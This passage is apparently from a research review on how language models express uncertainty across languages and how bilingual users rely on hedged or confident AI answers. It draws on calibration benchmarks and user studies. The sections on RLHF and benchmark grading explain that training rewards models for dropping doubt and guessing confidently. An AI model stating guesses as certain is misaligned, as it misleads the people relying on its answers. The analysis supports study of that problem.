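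| Model and test | Original language: accuracy / ECE | English: accuracy / ECE | Both: accuracy / ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, Belebele | 46.0% / 9.4% | 85.4% / 6.5% | 81.7% / 9.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Belebele | 44.6% / 12.4% | 44.3% / 12.8% | 44.3% / 14.1% |
| Qwen3 4B, MMLU-ProX-Lite | 28.6% / 12.8% | 35.9% / 18.2% | 44.6% / 17.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-ProX-Lite | 23.5% / 10.0% | 29.4% / 13.1% | 33.7% / 13.5% |

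Translation nearly doubled Qwen3's accuracy on Belebele, a multiple-choice test where the answer is in a passage the model has to read. The test requires no writing, so translation could not have helped this much unless Qwen3 understood the Urdu and Yoruba passages considerably less well than the English ones.

Belebele's questions are the same in every language, so a good English translation should be about as easy as the English original. Qwen3's results fit this, with 85% on the translated questions and 88% in the high-resource group. Llama's results are puzzling, because it scored 82% in the high-resource group but only 44% on the translated questions. Trouble with Urdu or Yoruba can't explain the low score, since the translated questions were in English, so a problem with the test seems more likely.

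On MMLU-ProX-Lite, which relies more on knowledge, English raised accuracy but worsened calibration for both models. With both languages in the prompt, Qwen3's accuracy rose by 16 points, but its ECE also rose by almost 5. Models also got some questions wrong when they saw both versions, despite answering them correctly in one language. Mitra and Agrawal therefore propose using the second language selectively. The model first answers from the original text alone, and a program adds the English version only if the confidence seems unreliable. They report accuracy gains of 25% to 37.7% in low-resource languages and reductions in calibration error of 3% to 6%. But the program selects its most reliable layers using only 20 examples per resource group, which is very few for estimating an ECE.

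The two studies can both be right, since one changed the language the model reasoned in and the other changed the language of the question. Reasoning in English may give better uncertainty estimates for questions the model has mostly understood, while translation helps with those it hasn't. Neither is a safe default for every question. Xue and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B answered questions about a particular culture more accurately when the prompt was in that culture's language.

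Alfarano and colleagues found that the best way to estimate a model's uncertainty also depends on its size. Methods based on the model's probabilities worked best for smaller models, while the uncertainty that models stated themselves worked best for larger ones. This helps developers who use a commercial model and can't see its probabilities. It also means that larger models may not state their confidence as poorly as 8-billion-parameter models do.

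### Training that rewards certainty

The explanations so far mostly concern numerical confidence. The wording of answers may have a different source, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers usually apply after instruction tuning. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which one they prefer, and the assistant learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

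In 2023, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues compared how often models, now outdated, used expressions of certainty (strengtheners) and uncertainty (weakeners) at these stages of training. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, the raw model and the instruction-tuned version produced more weakeners than strengtheners, while the version with RLHF did the reverse. Meta's Llama 2 models shifted in the same direction between the raw and fully trained versions.

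To see why, the researchers gave an open reward model questions about capital cities with only the beginning of an answer, such as "I think it's". Plain beginnings scored 4.03 on average, those expressing certainty 0.82, and those expressing doubt −1.86. Training with this reward model would therefore reward an assistant for leaving out expressions of doubt, but also words like "definitely".

The human comparisons behind the reward model show a similar but much weaker pattern. Weakeners appeared in 5.02% of the answers that people rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected answers, at 2.95% compared with 2.72%. The annotators were thus biased against expressions of doubt but did not prefer emphatic certainty. They may have rejected some hedged answers for being less accurate or less complete, which could explain part of the small difference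 in weakeners.

These results fit the behaviour of newer models in English, which leave most of their wrong answers unhedged but rarely write "definitely". They explain the difference between languages less well, because Zhou, Hwang and colleagues studied only English text and recruited only participants in the United States. Japanese annotators might penalize hedges less if they read them as politeness, or might penalize a blunt answer that Americans would prefer. Testing this would require repeating the analysis on Japanese preference data and counting hedges that express doubt separately from those that are merely polite.

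A second argument concerns the tests that developers use to judge their models. In 2025, Adam Kalai and colleagues argued that the usual way of grading rewards guessing. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average. That is better than nothing even when $p$ is tiny. If a wrong answer instead costs $c$ points, the average becomes $p - c(1-p)$, and guessing pays only when

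$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With a penalty of one point, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure. With a penalty of three points, the threshold is 75%.

This calculation is the same for every language, but it suggests how the same incentive could cause more harm in some languages than in others. A model that learns always to answer will make few confident errors in a language it knows well and many in one it knows badly, as GPT-3.5 did in Hindi. The calculation shows that the incentive rewards guessing, but not how much of a model's behaviour in any particular language comes from it, or why a model would add "definitely" to a guess instead of stating it plainly.

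Researchers could test the argument by training two copies of a model on the same English questions, penalizing only one of them for wrong answers, and comparing how often each declines to answer in other languages. If the penalty worked only in English, developers would need graded questions in many languages to correct the problem.

### English habits in other languages

Rathi and colleagues conjecture that English habits of certainty carry over into a model's other languages. This is plausible because so much of the training is in English, but it fits poorly with their own finding that GPT-4o's wording follows local norms. If GPT-4o simply applied English habits, its mix of markers would be similar in every language, but it hedged far more often in Japanese and used far more strengtheners in Mandarin.

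The prompts and labels in that experiment could explain some of these differences. The conjecture could also be true in a narrower form, in which a model uses local phrases but learns from English how closely they should match its chance of being right. It would then use "to omou" as often as Japanese writers do, but not mainly when its answer was doubtful. Counting how often each phrase appears can't detect this, so researchers would have to check whether changing the model's English wording also changes when it hedges in Japanese.

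Researchers could test whether hedging carries over between languages by tuning two copies of a raw model on the same English instructions, adding hedges to the uncertain answers for only one of them. If the copy trained on hedges then hedged more of its doubtful answers in Japanese and Mandarin than the other copy did, the habit would have carried over. Huang and colleagues found that tuning in other languages raised confidence in Yoruba, which makes such an effect more plausible. But they measured the probabilities of answer options, which may change without any change in wording.

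### The words the user reads

LACE and the French-trained probe change the confidence score attached to an answer but not its text. They can lower the score of a wrong answer from 90% to 30%, and the answer will still begin with "It is definitely". Label smoothing and reasoning in English do affect what a model writes, but the studies above evaluated them on numerical scores or on which option the model chose.

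A model may express doubt in its reasoning but leave it out of the final response, which is typically all that users read. In the Swahili example from *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning*, the model confidently presented the wrong solution in its final response without mentioning the uncertainty in its reasoning.

A developer could show the corrected confidence as a number or withhold answers that fall below a threshold. Making the wording match that confidence takes another step. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, first train a model to attach a confidence score to each sentence. The training rewards scores that match how consistently the model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. It gives extra weight to good responses where the model also accurately predicted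 how well its scores would match that consistency. A second model then rewrites the response using a list of suitable hedges for each score.

Human evaluators preferred the rewritten answers to the strongest alternative 96% of the time on average, for qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness. Because rewriting is separate from training, a developer can change the style without retraining the model. In principle, a developer could also use a different list of hedges for each language.

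Each list would need its own evidence about how readers understand the phrases, because a literal translation of an English list could make some answers sound more or less certain than the scores justify. The scores also have to be right. Liu and colleagues reward correctness and ordinary calibration, but their main target is consistency, which doesn't rule out confident mistakes.

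## When reliance on an AI answer is too much

A wrong answer that begins "It is definitely" does harm only if someone acts on it, so a reader who checks the answer first is unharmed. Even acting on an answer that turns out to be wrong isn't always a mistake.

### Trust and reliance

Relying on an answer means acting on it, which people can do without trusting its source. In a 2004 review of trust in automation, John Lee and Katrina See defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. A traveller who asks a chatbot when the train leaves and goes to the station without checking has relied on the answer, whether they trust the chatbot or are just in a hurry.

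*Rel-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) measured reliance because researchers can observe it. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) measured both trust and reliance in an experiment with a fictional medical search assistant. When the assistant sometimes wrote "I'm not sure, but", participants were less willing to use it (2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25) but rated its trustworthiness about the same (3.86 and 3.90). The results of trust questionnaires can therefore depend on the questions, and they don't show whether people acted on a particular answer.

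### Three standards for overreliance

Researchers call reliance on an AI system appropriate when it matches what the system can do, but they disagree about how to tell when people rely too much. Kim and colleagues judge reliance by the outcome, treating agreement with a wrong answer as a sign of overreliance and disagreement with a right one as a sign of underreliance.

This standard is easy to apply, but it relies on information that people didn't have when they accepted the answer. If a model is right 99 times in 100 and checking takes an hour, accepting its answer to a trivial question is sensible even if the answer turns out to be wrong. People can also reach the same wrong answer without help. On the questions that the assistant got wrong, participants who never saw its answers gave the same wrong answer about 35% of the time, compared with 67% for those who did, so only the difference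 of 32 points can be an effect of the assistant.

In 2023, Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed a way around such coincidences. People answer before they see the AI's advice, and researchers then count how often they rightly switch to the AI's answer and how often they rightly keep their own. This works only if people have an answer of their own, and Kim and colleagues did not expect their participants to have one for the medical questions.

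Another standard compares how often people rely on a model with how often it is right. In one part of *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues found that participants relied on 81% of answers with a strengthener when only 66% were right, and called this overreliance. But there is no reason the two percentages should match. Participants gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer and got nothing for looking up the answer instead. Someone who couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones would score 32 points on average by relying on all of 100 such answers, but only about 21 by relying on 66 of them.

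Researchers can also test whether people rely less on a model's answers when it expresses doubt. They can do this without knowing how accurate the model is, but the test shows only whether people respond to the wording. Someone who responds to Llama 3.1's strengtheners (phrases that express certainty) gains almost nothing, because Rathi and colleagues found that these phrases are very little help in telling whether an answer is right. People can also rely less on answers that express doubt and still rely too much on every kind of answer.

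### When checking is worth the cost

How likely an answer must be to be right before relying on it is justified depends on the cost of a mistake and the cost of checking. Let $p$ be the chance that the answer is right, $L$ the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and $c$ the cost of checking. Relying loses $(1-p)L$ on average. If checking always reveals the right answer, it costs only $c$, so relying is the better choice when

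$$(1-p)L < c, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > 1 - \frac{c}{L}$$

If a wrong train time would delay a traveller by 10 minutes, and the chatbot's answer has an 89% chance of being right, relying on the answer causes an average delay of 0.11 × 10 = 1.1 minutes. GPT-4o's English answers with a strengthener were right about 89% of the time in the test by Rathi and colleagues.

| Time needed to check | Chance of being right that justifies relying | Best choice at 89% |
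|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | Above 90% | Check |
| 2 minutes | Above 80% | Rely |

A reliance rate alone can't show overreliance, because the right rate depends on how long checking takes. Suppose 90% of travellers rely on such answers without checking. If checking takes one minute, all travellers should check, so the rate is far too high. If it takes two minutes, the rate is slightly too low, because the 10% who check are wasting their time.

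The required accuracy also rises quickly as mistakes become more serious. If a mistake would be a hundred times as bad as the inconvenience of checking, as it easily could be with a question about medication, relying on an unchecked answer makes sense only when accuracy is above 99%.

Checking doesn't always find the right answer. If it succeeds with probability $q$, the average loss after checking is $c + (1-q)L$, and relying is better when

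$$(q-p)L < c$$

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people without the assistant answered 74% of the questions correctly, mostly by searching the internet, while the assistant answered half correctly. Finding the answer themselves was worthwhile if a mistake was more than about four times as bad for them as the effort of searching. But someone who can't improve on the model's answer has no reason to spend time checking it, even if the model is often wrong.

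Users can only estimate $p$, the probability that the answer is correct, so a phrase such as "definitely" or "I'm not sure" helps only if it makes their estimate more accurate.

### Reliance on the opening words

The user study in *Relying on the Unreliable* isolated the effect of wording by hiding the answers. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues showed 25 people in the United States difficult questions about capital cities, each with only the start of a reply from an AI agent called Marvin, such as "I think it's". For each of 106 questions, participants chose whether to rely on Marvin or look up the answer later. The phrases came from models available in 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.

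Participants relied on nearly 90% of the replies that expressed certainty and about 10% of those that expressed uncertainty. They relied on plain replies, such as "The answer is...", about as often as on those that expressed certainty.

The researchers then showed complete answers to three new groups of 25 people, who received feedback after each of 50 questions. For one group, Marvin used strengtheners only for right answers and weakeners only for wrong ones. This group relied on 94% of the answers with strengtheners in the early rounds and 99% after about 20 rounds, while its reliance on answers with weakeners fell from 7% to about 1%.

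For another group, Marvin expressed certainty in five wrong answers among the first 20 questions. Participants made the right choice in 76% of these rounds and 86% of the remaining ones, even though Marvin's wording was by then perfectly reliable. When Marvin instead began by expressing doubt about some right answers, the figures were 66% and 98%. People thus recovered from misplaced doubt, but 50 questions were not enough for them to recover fully from misplaced certainty. The researchers removed the worst-performing 20% of participants to exclude careless answers, so ordinary users may learn less well.

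*Rel-A.I.* used a similar game to study how context changes reliance on the same phrase. In each of three experiments, fifty people played with several agents and then rated how warm, competent and humanlike each one seemed. As in the main test with Marvin, they never saw the answers. They knew that their points didn't affect their pay.

In one of these experiments, a confident agent and an unconfident one replied to the same 30 questions. Both used moderate markers, but the confident agent also used strengtheners, while the unconfident one also used weakeners.

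| Kind of phrase | Confident agent | Unconfident agent |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthener | 95.2% | – |
| Moderate marker | 52.4% | 57.4% |
| Weakener | – | 9.6% |

*Share of replies that participants relied on*

Participants relied slightly more on phrases of moderate confidence when the agent's other answers expressed doubt. "I'm pretty sure it's" seems weaker next to "I'm certain it's" than next to "It could be". Because the meaning of a phrase depends partly on what else the model usually writes, people may rely to different degrees on two models that are equally accurate when they write "I'm pretty sure".

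Reliance also varied by topic. Participants relied on 90% of replies with strengtheners when the topic was college mathematics and 83% when it was law. Friendly greetings raised reliance by an average of less than 2 percentage points. *Rel-A.I.* also reports a 30% difference in reliance between people who saw the greeting agent as more competent and those who saw it as less competent, but this is a correlation and doesn't show that perceived competence caused the difference.

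In these games, an answer only has to be more likely right than wrong for relying on it to score better, on average, than looking it up. Relying on a right answer scores one point more than looking it up, and relying on a wrong answer scores one point less. A reliance rate of 95% for strengtheners therefore suggests that nearly everyone thought the answers were more likely right than wrong, not that people thought they had a 95% chance of being right. For moderate markers, people were split roughly in half, so a phrase such as "I believe it's" is a poor way to tell a mixed audience whether to check.

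### Doubt in a complete answer

Kim and colleagues tested expressions of doubt in a more realistic task. In September 2023, they gave 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups saw complete answers with sources, based on real output from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, while a fourth had no assistant. Everyone could search the internet. The assistant was right on four questions and wrong on four.

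For two of the groups, half the answers opened with a phrase expressing doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems"). The researchers placed these phrases at random, so an answer with one was no more likely to be wrong than an answer without one.

| Group | Agreed with the assistant | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No doubt expressed | 80.9% | 63.9% |
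| First-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No assistant | 58.4% | 74.2% |

When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it significantly less and answered more accurately than when it expressed no doubt. Impersonal doubt had smaller effects that could be due to chance. The two kinds of doubt did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy, so these results don't prove that first-person wording works better.

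The two wordings may also have different effects. Impersonal doubt raised participants' accuracy from 33% to 48% when the assistant was wrong, but lowered it from 95% to 83% when the assistant was right. It therefore replaced much of the overreliance with underreliance. First-person doubt had smaller effects, raising accuracy from 44% to 52% when the assistant was wrong and lowering it from 92% to 89% when the assistant was right.

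People who saw first-person doubt in some of the AI's answers also did better when the AI was wrong but expressed no doubt. They got 44% of these questions right, compared with 33% in the group that never saw any doubt. Reading "I'm not sure" in some answers may have made people more careful with all of them. These comparisons were exploratory, so a new experiment would need to confirm them.

Since the doubt was random, it couldn't have helped participants pick out the wrong answers, so their accuracy must have improved because they checked or thought harder. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, a pilot study by Sohn, Hong and Park with only six participants, also links doubt to checking. Participants opened the source for 70% of answers with doubt and 30% of those without.

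### What people think the model knows

Readers may also rely on an answer because they overestimate how likely it is to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the United States to estimate, from the text alone, how likely a model's answers were to be right. The answers, each with the model's explanation, came from GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 for multiple-choice questions and from a version of GPT-4o for trivia.

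When people read the models' ordinary explanations, their estimates barely separated right answers from wrong ones. The estimates had an AUROC between 0.59 and 0.60 for the three models, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own probabilities. The probabilities thus contained useful information about the models' errors that readers didn't get from the explanations.

People also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. This may be partly because the researchers picked questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 were right only about half the time. Participants who expected the accuracy they knew from everyday use would have seemed overconfident even if that expectation was reasonable.

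In a second experiment, the explanations contained "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People gave higher estimates of the chance that an answer was right when the phrase expressed more certainty, so they understood the phrases. Longer explanations also raised their estimates, but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers then kept only the estimates for answers whose wording happened to match the model's confidence. These estimates were better calibrated and better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. But nobody used an assistant whose wording was consistently reliable, so the result doesn't show how people would adapt to one.

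Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves after seeing the model's answer. Matching wording improved their estimates but not the accuracy of their own answers. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. They had to use their own knowledge, which was usually no better than the model's. An honest "I'm not sure" therefore helps mainly when the reader can find a better answer elsewhere.

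### Showing uncertainty in more detail

A newer experiment tested whether a more detailed display of uncertainty would help. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. One group saw no uncertainty. The others saw one of the following:

- a single percentage for the whole answer
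- a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a percentage for each
- red shading on individual words, darker where the model was less certain of the word

None of the displays significantly changed how accurately people answered. The shading raised agreement with the model from 67% to 73%, and the increase was about the same whether the model was right or wrong, so people relied on it more without becoming more selective. They may have agreed more because a text with only a few shaded words can look mostly certain.

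People who saw the uncertainty diagram opened a source for 32% of questions, compared with 56% for those who saw no uncertainty display, and they also searched the web less. Villavicencio and colleagues see this as a shift from independent checking towards reliance on the model and its uncertainty display. But both groups agreed with the model about equally often and were about equally accurate, so the extra checking did little to help the group without the diagram.

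The displays differed in format and in how the researchers computed the uncertainty, so the level of detail may not explain the differences between them. The percentages and shading could also be wrong. The researchers kept answers in which the model was confidently mistaken, because such systems often behave that way.

### How far English speakers adjust

English speakers respond strongly to words of doubt when they have little else to go on, but less when they see a complete answer.

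| Experiment | What participants saw | Relied or agreed, no doubt | Relied or agreed, doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou, Hwang and colleagues | Opening words only | About 90% | About 10% |
| *Rel-A.I.* | Opening words only | 95% | 10% |
| Kim and colleagues, impersonal doubt | Answer and sources | 85% | 71% |
| Kim and colleagues, first-person doubt | Answer and sources | 80% | 73% |

The results aren't directly comparable, because agreement includes people who checked and reached the same conclusion. With yes-or-no questions, people who never saw the assistant gave the same answer as it did 58% of the time. Impersonal doubt cut the assistant's influence, measured as agreement above that level, from 26 percentage points to 13. First-person doubt cut it from 21 points to 15.

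The games probably still exaggerate how much people adjust. Looking up an answer took no effort, since participants only had to say they would do it later. They also saw dozens of replies that differed mainly in how certain they sounded, which drew attention to the wording. In ordinary use, people have to interrupt what they are doing to check an answer, and a fluent explanation gives them other reasons to believe it.

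All of these experiments used English and most recruited only people in the United States, so they can't show how speakers of other languages respond. They also used pre-2025 models or answers that were wrong about half the time. People who use more accurate assistants may have good reason to rely on them more, but will also have fewer chances to learn which answers to doubt.

### Why plain answers may matter more

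If people rely on plain answers almost as often as on answers with a strengthener, such as "I'm certain", adding one can hardly increase reliance. Plain answers are also much more common. The models in *Relying on the Unreliable* used an epistemic marker in only about 5% of answers when the prompt didn't ask for one.

Removing every "definitely" from AI answers would prevent few mistakes. In the newer test by Sadi and colleagues, only 2 of every 100 wrong answers contained an assertive phrase like that, while about 73 contained neither an assertive phrase nor a hedge. Even if people relied on both of the assertive answers and only half of those 73, the 73 would mislead them about 18 times as often.

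The 90% reliance on plain replies comes from a single group of 25 people, and *Rel-A.I.* left plain replies out because of that result. Those participants also saw replies that expressed doubt, so they could reasonably take a plain reply as confident. When an assistant answers almost everything plainly, users lack that contrast and can't tell from the wording which answers to check. They may learn to be sceptical of all its answers, or they may rely on all of them out of habit.

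Zhou, Hwang and colleagues suggest that models should express doubt without being asked and use plain statements only when they are confident. A plain answer would then be informative, if the model's confidence is accurate. But doubt about a right answer can lead people to reject it, as impersonal doubt seems to have done in the experiment by Kim and colleagues.

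## How people's reliance changes with the language, and the risk that results

Rathi and colleagues tested the same bilingual people in English and in their other language, which avoided comparing groups that differ in much more than language, such as Americans and Japanese people. Experiments in English alone can't show whether people treat "I think" the same way in another language.

### The same people in two languages

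The researchers recruited 45 bilinguals for each of three languages (French, German and Japanese) through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Participants had to rate their own proficiency as advanced or better. Each saw 30 geography questions in English and 30 in the other language, with the order of the languages randomized. The questions came from the 60 hardest on the quiz site Sporcle, so few people would know the answers. The researchers translated the questions with Google Translate.

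As in *Rel-A.I.*, participants saw only the opening of the AI's reply. For example, they might see the question "What is the capital of Malawi?" followed by "It is most likely", without the name of a city. They then chose between "Use the AI's response" and "I'll look it up myself later".

In each language, 25 openings came from phrases GPT-4o had produced: five strengtheners, 15 moderate markers and five weakeners. The researchers added five plain openings, such as "The answer is". They left out Mandarin because the models produced too few weakeners in that language.

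| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on replies with a strengthener | 66.34% | 54.54% | 61.90% | 78.91% |

People relied on strengtheners more than on moderate markers or weakeners in every language, and they tended to rely on plain openings even more.

When the researchers compared people's choices in their two languages, they found that participants relied more on Japanese markers of every strength than on English ones. Participants relied less on German strengtheners than on English ones, but their reliance on weakeners and moderate markers did not differ significantly between German and English. They relied on French markers about as much as on English ones.

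Participants in *Rel-A.I.* relied on English strengtheners 95% of the time, compared with 66% in this study. This gap between two English samples is wider than any gap between languages in the table. The level of reliance therefore depends heavily on who takes part and how the task works, so it is more informative to look at how the same person's reliance changes between languages.

The samples are also small. The Japanese figure comes from about 225 choices, with 45 people each judging five strengtheners. The margin of error would be about 5 percentage points if all the choices were independent, but it is probably larger because choices by the same person probably aren't.

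### What the English average hides

The English figure of 66.34% is an average over all three groups. Subtracting it from the Japanese figure therefore doesn't compare the same people.

Reliance on French strengtheners was 12 points below the English average, yet Rathi and colleagues report that people responded to French and English markers in roughly the same way. Both can be true if the French speakers also relied less on English strengtheners than the other groups did.

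Suppose their English rate was the same as their French rate, 54.5%. The German and Japanese speakers must then have averaged about 72% in English to bring the overall figure to 66.3%. If those two groups were alike in English, the changes within each group would be:

| Group | Reliance in English (estimated) | Reliance in the other language | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| French speakers | 54.5% | 54.5% | 0 |
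| German speakers | 72.2% | 61.9% | −10 points |
| Japanese speakers | 72.2% | 78.9% | +7 points |

On this estimate, switching to Japanese raised reliance on strengtheners by 7 points, not the 13 the published averages suggest. The increase would be larger if the Japanese speakers relied on them less in English than the German speakers did. Rathi and colleagues chart the actual changes but don't give the numbers.

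### Why more hedging might not protect Japanese speakers

One might expect people to rely less on GPT-4o in Japanese because it hedges so much more there. Rathi and colleagues argue that this protection fails. Their argument has four steps:

1. GPT-4o hedges far more in Japanese. Weakeners made up 59% of its markers there and 4% in English.
2. If people responded to Japanese markers as they do to English ones, they would rely on the Japanese answers less often.
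3. The same people in fact rely more on Japanese markers of every strength.
4. This increase is large enough to cancel the effect of the extra hedging.

The experiment directly supports the third step, but the conclusion also requires the fourth, which depends on how large the increase is. Rathi and colleagues give numerical reliance rates only for strengtheners. The table below uses invented values, marked with an asterisk, for the missing rates to show how large the increase would have to be.

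| | Strengthener | Moderate marker | Weakener | All markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of markers, English | 42% | 54% | 4% | 100% |
| Share of markers, Japanese | 20%* | 21%* | 59% | 100% |
| Reliance, English | 66% | 50%* | 30%* | 56% |
| Reliance, Japanese | 79% | 65%* | 45%* | 56% |

If people treated Japanese markers like English ones, their overall reliance would fall from 56% to about 41%. For the total to return to 56% in this example, reliance on weakeners would have to rise from 30% to 45%, and reliance on moderate markers from 50% to 65%. With a smaller increase, the extra hedging in Japanese would still offer some protection against overreliance.

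Even a complete cancellation wouldn't prove that people rely too much on hedged answers in Japanese, because GPT-4o's hedged answers may be right quite often. The model got 77% of the Japanese questions right overall and 85% of those it answered with a strengthener. If answers with a marker were as accurate as those without one, between 71% and 77% of the answers with a weakener or a moderate marker were right. Someone who relies on such answers despite the hedge may be right to do so, at least when a mistake would do little harm.

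### Other explanations for the Japanese result

Rathi and colleagues conclude that hedges are weaker signs of doubt in Japanese. Politeness could explain this, since readers who expect hedges as a courtesy have less reason to take them as doubt. There is good evidence that Japanese writers soften their language for social reasons. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026), Sakai, Shoda and colleagues asked 86 Japanese and 89 American employees to email a supervisor in their own language. Without AI help, the Japanese emails contained more markers of indirectness and politeness per 100 words. But the difference came mainly from apologies, polite requests and intensifiers such as "sincerely", which have little to do with doubt about a fact.

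Politeness explains the extra reliance on weakeners (phrases that express uncertainty) better than the extra reliance on strengtheners (phrases that express certainty). Reliance on strengtheners might also rise because a strong phrase stands out more in a language where people usually hedge. A simpler possible explanation for both is that these participants were more willing to use an AI's answer in Japanese, however it was worded.

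These explanations lead to different predictions. If hedges signal less doubt in Japanese, the gap in reliance between strengtheners and weakeners should be smaller than in English. If people are more willing to rely on AI in Japanese, reliance should rise about equally for every marker and for plain openings. Rathi and colleagues report an increase only for openings with a marker, which counts somewhat against a general rise. But people already relied on plain openings so often that there may have been little room for an increase.

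**The phrases may not be equivalent across languages.** The researchers chose phrases separately for each language, using labels from raters of that language. GPT-4o's most frequent English weakeners were phrases such as "It could be X" and "It might be X", which only raise a possibility. Most of the Japanese ones were phrases such as "I think it is X" and "I think X is correct", which state a belief. If the phrases in the experiment differed in the same way, people may have relied more on Japanese weakeners because they express more certainty.

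This is probably the most serious alternative explanation for the result on weakeners. It is less convincing for strengtheners, where the lists are more alike. For instance, the Japanese "X ni chigai nai" means roughly "It must be X".

Testing the same bilingual crowdworkers twice removes differences in age, education and general attitudes to AI, but not in how well they know each language. A native English speaker who learned Japanese and a native Japanese speaker who learned English could both qualify, but they might interpret "to omou" ("I think") quite differently. People who use English every day may also respond to Japanese hedges differently from people who speak only Japanese.

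**Translation may have changed the questions.** Most of the questions were probably short enough for Google Translate to handle, and each participant saw a random selection, so no single mistranslation should matter much. But the Japanese questions could have seemed harder or less natural overall. People who found them hard to search for might have preferred the AI's answer.

Participants saw no city name, so they had no answer to judge, only the question and the wording. This probably made the wording matter more than it would in a normal conversation. Participants also seem to have had nothing at stake, since Rathi and colleagues mention no points or payment for good choices. Both conditions were the same in each language, so they can't explain the Japanese increase by themselves. They could contribute to it if people imagined that looking something up would take more effort in one language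 than in the other.

### Warmth in one language, competence in another

Other research on people who use AI in two languages doesn't point to a general preference for either the native language or English. Armagan-Bogatekin (2026), in *When AI feels more human*, had 33 Turkish speakers with good English chat with ChatGPT for about five minutes in each language, then interviewed them. The coders counted the passages in which people described an emotional connection or called the system intelligent or efficient:

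| | Turkish | English |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional connection | 119 passages | 29 passages |
| Perceived intelligence | 46 passages | 159 passages |

One participant said that Turkish answers made them feel more confident, but that they also trusted the system because it was based on Western technology and English sources. Another found ChatGPT "ignorant" in Turkish.

A warm conversation might make people less likely to check an answer, while doubts about the model's Turkish might make them more likely to check. The study didn't measure which effect was stronger. Everyone also asked about stress in Turkish first and then about motivation in English, so the order and the topic could account for part of the difference between the two languages.

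In an older survey, reported in *Learning Affects Trust* (2022), people who usually spoke to voice assistants in their first language rated Amazon's Alexa as more correct than those who used another language did (4.03 versus 3.00 out of 5, before a workshop). But only 17% of participants were in the second group, and their lower ratings could reflect real mistakes, since Alexa may have understood their speech less well.

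### Whether experience carries over between languages

People who use a model in two languages may let how well it worked in one affect how they judge it in the other. *Mind the Gap! Choice Independence in Using Multilingual LLMs* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 32 bilingual writers. Each wrote an advertisement for the World Wildlife Fund in English and another in Spanish, with help from Llama 3.1 8B. In the researchers' benchmarks, the model followed instructions better in English.

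Half the writers began in English and half in Spanish. Those who began in English asked the model to draft English text 28 times in total, while those who had used it in Spanish first did so only 10 times, although the English model was the same. Biswas and colleagues conclude that people generalized from the weaker Spanish assistant to the English one. Writers who began in English also used the Spanish assistant more than those who began in Spanish.

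Chance differences between the two groups could produce the same pattern. The 16 writers who began in English used the drafting tool more in both languages. If a few of them happened to like the tool, the group's counts would have been higher in both whatever the order. Their final English texts were also about 15% more similar to the model's output than the other group's, but for Spanish texts the difference was only 1%.

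If the carryover is real, a model's mistakes in one language could make bilingual users too cautious about its answers in another. The experiment by Rathi and colleagues couldn't test this, because participants never found out whether any reply was right. Their results reflect what people expect from wording before they have experience with a particular model.

### Comparisons between countries

Studies that compare countries mix the effects of language with those of culture, work and familiarity with AI. Their results also depend on how they define reliance.

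In the email experiment by Sakai and colleagues, 96.6% of Japanese participants asked for an AI draft in both tasks that offered one, compared with 64.0% of Americans. But among those who did, words from the draft made up slightly less of Japanese participants' emails (87% to 90%) than of Americans' (about 94%). This second comparison leaves out the Americans who avoided the drafts, so those who remained may have been more favourable to AI than Americans in general.

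The Japanese participants kept more of an indirect, apologetic draft than of a direct one (90% and 87%), while the Americans kept about the same amount of each. This fits the idea that softened wording doesn't discourage Japanese readers. But accepting the tone of an email is very different from accepting a fact, and sounding rude to a supervisor may have worse consequences in Japan.

The effect of conversation style on trust also varies by country. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 2,400 people in six countries chat with versions of GPT-4o in their native languages. In a game with real incentives, participants decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot. On average, they entrusted about as many to the most humanlike version as to the least humanlike one.

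Self-reported trust varied more. It rose in Brazil with more humanlike versions of the chatbot but fell in Japan with a version that used emojis, informal language and varying response times without being especially warm. These results are exploratory because only about 100 people used each version in each country. They make it doubtful that Japanese speakers simply trust chatbots more, since their trust depended on how the chatbot behaved.

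Sakai and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 50% of Americans but only 28% of Japanese people felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. This fits the higher reliance in Japanese, but people can be unconcerned about AI and still check its answers. Differences in attitude between countries also can't directly explain why the same person relies more on AI in one language than in another.

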